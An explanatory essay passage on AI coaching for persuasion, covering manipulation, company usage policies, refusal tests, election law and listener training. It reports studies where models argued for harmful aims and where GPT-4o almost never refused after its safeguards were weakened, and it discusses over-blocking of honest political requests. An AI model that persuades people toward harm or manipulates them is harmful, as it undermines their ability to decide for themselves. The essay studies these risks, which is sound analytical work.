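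A simpler tool adds arguments instead of seeking agreement. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, had groups of four or five people chat for ten minutes about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the chat with a list of arguments from 66 experts and raised one nobody had mentioned. Across two experiments with 4,397 people, groups with the bot voiced about 5% to 13% more distinct arguments. In the first experiment, groups averaged 16.2 arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it.

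The bot could supply three arguments per chat, so people may have gained one or two just by taking up its suggestions. Participation became no more balanced, and people often felt that the discussion represented them less well. In the second experiment, they also felt they had less opportunity to take part. Perhaps they disliked having a moderator repeatedly point out what they had missed. Telling people that the bot was an AI made no clear difference to the number of arguments.

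Enríquez and colleagues argue that developers should build AI for this kind of discussion on a large scale. They want it to preserve people's freedom to decide, encourage respect, give everyone an equal voice and support active citizens without replacing them. They prefer AI that finds agreement among statements people have written over AI that, like the Habermas Machine, writes the agreement itself. They admit that the evidence comes from carefully designed settings and that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views.

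In one experiment they describe, which is close to coaching, a model asked people to spell out the arguments for their position and gave them no new information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives. A coach could do the same for the daughter by asking her to explain why a sensible person might refuse the vaccine. But someone who wants to win has little reason to choose such a coach, so tools like these probably depend on a council, school or platform to require them.

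### When does persuasion become manipulation?

For Habermas, an ideal discussion allows "no force except that of the better argument". El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) turn this ideal into working definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Like Jones and Bergen, they distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. They define AI output as manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs or behaviour by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

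Rational persuasion respects listeners because it leaves the judgement to them, but it can still end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Manipulation, on the usual view, wrongs people even when it benefits them, as when someone is frightened into a vaccination that saves their life, though other considerations can outweigh that wrong.

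The definitions don't settle whether the most effective AI persuasion is manipulative, because nobody knows why making more claims works. The persuasion is rational if people change their minds because of accurate facts, but it exploits a mental shortcut if they are swayed by the number of claims, even when every claim is true.

Many philosophers think that manipulation must be covert, though others dispute this. Hiding a coach does not by itself make the reasons it supplies manipulative. The father doesn't know that his daughter has been coached, but he can weigh her reasons as well as if she had found them in a library. The hidden coach matters more when he relies on her words as evidence about her. If a model wrote "I lie awake worrying about you" and she sleeps soundly, the message misrepresents her, as it would if a friend had written it.

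A coach that recommends whatever has worked before is a harder case. Suppose it tells the daughter to mention her late mother before she raises the vaccine, because grieving people give in more easily. She may think the suggestion is kind and follow it sincerely. One common definition of manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, which she lacks. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition doesn't require intention, because it is based on how the output is likely to work. It would cover a message that she sends word for word, but their paper excludes general advice on how to persuade, and much of what a coach provides is advice.

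The daughter is therefore responsible for judging the coach's suggestions, because her father sees only what she says. Before using one, she can ask the coach why it should work. She is giving him a reason if the coach answers that the suggestion addresses his bad experience with an earlier vaccine, but not if it answers that he will be too upset to argue.

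## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

The daughter can judge her coach's suggestions. The company behind the model can also make it refuse some requests, lawmakers can forbid some uses, and listeners can learn to be warier. Most existing safeguards deal with organised deception or with AI that addresses people directly. They do little about a private person who gets advice from a chatbot and then speaks in her own words.

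### What the companies allow

In general, OpenAI's rules let political campaigns use AI for coaching but not for direct persuasion. Under *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may use ChatGPT to help with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. It may not use OpenAI's models to write campaign messages at scale, run chatbots that talk to voters, or work out which voter should get which message. Tailored messages are prohibited even if a person checks them before they go out. OpenAI says the restrictions are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

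These rules would forbid the texting bots that American campaigns used in 2026, if the bots ran on OpenAI's models. They would probably also forbid a campaign from giving its supporters a tool that writes to their friends for them. But they seem to allow an individual supporter to ask ChatGPT how to win over a friend.

Anthropic once banned all campaign and lobbying content, but it has loosened its rules twice. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the ban had also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025, the company banned only political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026. It drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026).

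Anthropic also gathered its scattered rules against covert influence into one section, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The section forbids fake personas and news sites, hidden sponsors, and planting misleading material for search engines and AI systems to pick up. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) doesn't mention campaigning but forbids deception, including misleading claims about democratic processes.

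| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone prepare their own honest political speech | Allows it | Allows it | Has no rule against it |
| Writing honest campaign messages for thousands of voters | Bans it | Allows it, but automated messages must not hide that they come from AI | Has no rule against it |
| Running fake accounts that pose as ordinary citizens | Bans it | Bans it | Bans deceptive actions in general |

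All three companies would let the daughter prepare for Sunday lunch, but the sceptical uncle's case is harder. Anthropic forbids creating misleading health information whatever the user's motive, while Google forbids misleading claims about harmful health practices only when the user intends to deceive. If the uncle sincerely believes that vaccines are dangerous and has a model write false claims about them, he breaks Anthropic's rule but perhaps not Google's.

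Google and Anthropic both have rules about what users tell other people. Google forbids users from trying to deceive people by falsely claiming that a human alone created a text. The daughter would break this rule if she sent her father a message written by Gemini, Google's model, and told him she had written every word, but apparently not if she said nothing. Anthropic requires users who pass on certain kinds of AI advice, including recommendations about medical treatment, to have a qualified person review it and to tell the recipient that AI was involved. Advice to get vaccinated could arguably count. Neither company could enforce its rule at lunch, because neither can hear what she says there.

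### Persuasion as a risk to test for

AI companies also publish risk frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the level at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside abilities such as hacking and helping make biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list and left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework again in August 2026, but because of hacking rather than persuasion.

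Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A coach that adds about one point to a conversation would presumably fall far short of that threshold.

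There is a reasonable argument for OpenAI's decision. Tests before release measure how well a model persuades people who are already paying attention, but most campaigns and influence operations struggle to get attention at all. How people use a model may therefore matter more than a small difference in its ability. But a company with no threshold for persuasion has not committed to act if a much more persuasive model appears.

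### Will a model refuse?

Usage rules do little if the model helps anyone who asks. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models argue for harmful aims. The 600 positions ranged from the claim that cake is better than pie to the suggestion that the listener kidnap people for ransom. Each model argued with a simulated user, and another model judged whether the first had tried to persuade the user.

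Every model tested argued for the harmless positions, and many also argued for harmful ones. GPT-4o refused only 10% to 40% of the time when the position encouraged plainly harmful acts. Claude 4 Opus refused more often but still tried to persuade in about 30% of the worst cases. GPT-4o almost never refused after the researchers used a known method to weaken its safeguards.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies can fix some of these failures once they know about them. After the researchers told Google, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 argued for extreme aims fell by more than 50 percentage points in a later version.

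Anthropic reports better results for elections in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It gave two of its models 300 harmful requests, such as writing election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign material. Opus 4.7 handled all of them appropriately and Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%, or about one mistake. In longer simulated conversations that used the tactics of influence operations, the figures fell to 94% for Opus and 90% for Sonnet.

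An operator can try more than once. If a 6% failure rate meant a 6% chance of getting help each time, and the attempts were independent, then the chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts would be:

**1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 0.52**

In practice, repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice and ban the account.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run an influence operation without a person guiding each step. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. The models were therefore refusing work they were often able to do, and an equally capable model that people could download and alter might not have these safeguards.

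In both sets of tests, the model did the persuading itself or produced the deceptive material. The results therefore don't show how often a model would coach someone who planned to deceive a relative.

Refusal tests also don't show whether the arguments would work. Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025) that these tests are simple enough to run regularly. But influence also depends on who is listening, how long the conversation lasts and where it takes place, so Gausen considers randomised trials with people the best test.

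Persuasion tests that use a second AI in place of people can be misleading. In an OpenAI test where one model tries to persuade another to give it money, GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried the same task on people, and 32.4% of the control group agreed to pay. Even that figure may be too high, because the participants knew they would not lose real money.

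### When honest and deceptive requests look alike

A model can refuse to recruit for a terrorist group because the request reveals the aim, but much deceptive persuasion starts with a request that an honest person might also make. For example, a user might ask for a short, friendly post by a mother of two who is worried about vaccine side effects. The user may be that mother, or may run 300 fake accounts, and the model can't tell which from the request. A question about how to win an elderly man's trust could come from his daughter or from someone who wants his savings.

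Companies can learn more from an account's history than from a single request. For example, a user who asks for the same opinion in fifty different voices is easy to suspect. Reviewing account history works better against large operations than against one person lying to another.

Stricter refusals would mostly affect honest users, because there are so many more of them. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics or social issues, and about 0.002% involved requests that broke the company's election rules. In a million conversations, that would be 57,500 political ones, of which 20 broke the rules. Suppose a filter blocked 90% of the rule-breaking conversations and mistakenly blocked 1% of the other political ones (both rates are invented):

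**rule-breaking conversations blocked = 20 × 0.90 = 18**

**honest conversations blocked = 57,480 × 0.01 ≈ 575**

About 97% of the blocked conversations would be honest. The true share of deceptive requests may be higher than 0.002%, because a company cannot count deceptive requests that it mistakes for honest ones. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse remained rare, but it may understate misuse for the same reason.

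### Does the law reach a coached person?

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A coach that helps someone explain the risks of flu does none of this. A coach built to help swindlers gain pensioners' trust might, but it is less clear that the ban applies because the technique would reach the victim through a person.

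The Act also generally requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and it requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest. But publishers don't need the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so much AI-assisted writing wouldn't need a label. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the duties that the Act places on users, so neither the daughter nor the uncle would have to say at lunch that they had used a chatbot.

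Separate EU rules on political advertising have applied since October 2025. Political advertisements must show who paid for them and whether they targeted particular groups. The rules also limit the use of personal data for targeting. The rules can cover a party's own messages as well as paid advertisements, but not opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

American law is patchier. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that automated calls with AI-generated voices fall under existing restrictions on artificial voices, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI supports a bill in Congress that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. Many states already restrict deceptive AI-made images, audio or video of candidates, or require labels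 on them, though courts have struck down some of these laws. California also forbids using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is human.

None of these rules applies to a private person who uses a chatbot's advice to make an honest argument. If the person commits fraud or intimidates voters, older laws apply, and prosecutors don't have to prove that AI helped with the words.

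A law requiring people to disclose AI coaching would be very hard to enforce. OpenAI has begun adding invisible watermarks to the images its models make, but a sentence that someone remembers and repeats can't carry one. Such a law would also cover a lot of harmless help, such as practising a difficult conversation or finding a clearer word.

### Labels and warnings

Even when a message can be labelled, the label may not make it less persuasive. Fan and colleagues cite two recent studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated, or warning people of possible bias, did not reliably reduce the messages' influence. The vaccine study by Karinshak and colleagues suggests the same.

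A warning may reduce persuasion more if it gives people a specific reason for distrust, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about partisan bias did. But their chatbot was correcting misconceptions, so the warning made people less likely to accept accurate information.

### Training listeners to resist

Fan and colleagues tried training people before they met the persuader. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, users play a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and choose the replies that people would prefer. Some examples show how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

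The researchers randomly assigned people to take the tutorial or watch a video about the history of AI, and analysed results from 274 Americans. Each person then faced one of three AI persuaders, which either asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money without offering a good reason, or recommended hotels. Those who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded.

This doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. If p is the share who are persuaded, then:

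**odds = p / (1 − p)**

In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay when the AI requested money for no good reason, which is odds of 0.324 / 0.676 = 0.48. If the tutorial reduced the odds by 42% in every scenario, they would fall to 0.28 here, or about 22% of people. The tutorial would then have protected about 10 people in 100.

The evidence for an effect is weak. The p-value was .045, just under the usual threshold of .05, and the confidence interval runs from 66% lower odds to 1% lower. Nobody lost real money, and the researchers tested people straight after the tutorial, so the effect may wear off. It's also unclear how the tutorial might have worked. People who took it said they understood AI better, but neither that understanding nor their trust in AI explained the difference in persuasion.

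The tutorial also seemed to make people less receptive to the charity and the hotel recommendations, so it may have made them harder to persuade of anything. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they point out that trained participants rated the hotel adviser as more truthful than untrained ones did, which they take as a sign that people could still tell good persuasion from bad. That doesn't show that trained participants made better choices. Such training may also do little for the father, because he hears the arguments from his daughter and has no reason to think about language models.

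### Learning whom to distrust

Experiments by Jones and colleagues showed that people can learn to distrust an unreliable adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Even then, the effect may be limited. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5 and saw the right answer after each conversation. For some students, the model argued for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions. When it disagreed with these students, it persuaded them 56% of the time on the first question and 35% on the fourth.

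The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and this time the model's success rate was 61%, compared with about 40% expected by chance. After four wrong answers in a row, the students had still not learned to ignore it on a subject where they lacked confidence. In two later experiments, the last question was one that people had felt confident about, which may explain why the paper's headline figure for a consistently wrong model is much lower, at 21%.

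The instructions had warned the students that the adviser might be wrong and told them to think critically, so a general warning was not enough. Afterwards, the students had a fairly good idea of how often it had been wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it had made mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

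Coaching makes this kind of learning harder because the listener doesn't see the adviser. If the doctor corrects something the daughter said on the chatbot's advice, her father may learn to doubt her on medical matters, but he can't learn to doubt the chatbot. The daughter can learn to doubt it only if he tells her about the correction. If he changes the subject, she may keep trusting a chatbot that has misled her.

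### How far should companies restrict advocacy?

Restrictions by developers are easiest to justify when later defences are weak. If labels rarely help and voters seldom learn which claims were false, the developer may be the last one who can easily stop a deceptive campaign. OpenAI's limit on mass campaign messages also spares the company from judging which opinions are acceptable. But the limit applies to honest campaigns too, including small ones that can't afford writers.

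The first argument for unrestricted access is that advocacy is a normal part of democracy. Wealthy campaigns have always had speechwriters and media trainers, and a chatbot offers some of the same help to people who could never hire them. A company whose chatbot refused to argue for certain views would also gain power over public debate, and determined propagandists could still switch to other tools.

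Free access seems the better policy for coaching. A coach adds about one point by the best estimate, and may add nothing. The persuader still has to find listeners and answer to them for what she says. A company could catch the few dishonest users only by turning away many honest ones. Restrictions make more sense for fake accounts and automated messages, because one operator can reach thousands of people without answering to any of them.

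Live suggestions could blur this distinction. A volunteer who only has to approve each reply the AI suggests might hold fifty text conversations at once. OpenAI's rules would probably forbid this, since they cover tailored campaign messages even when a person reviews each one. Anthropic's ban on automated messages that hide their origin might not apply, because a person sends each message.
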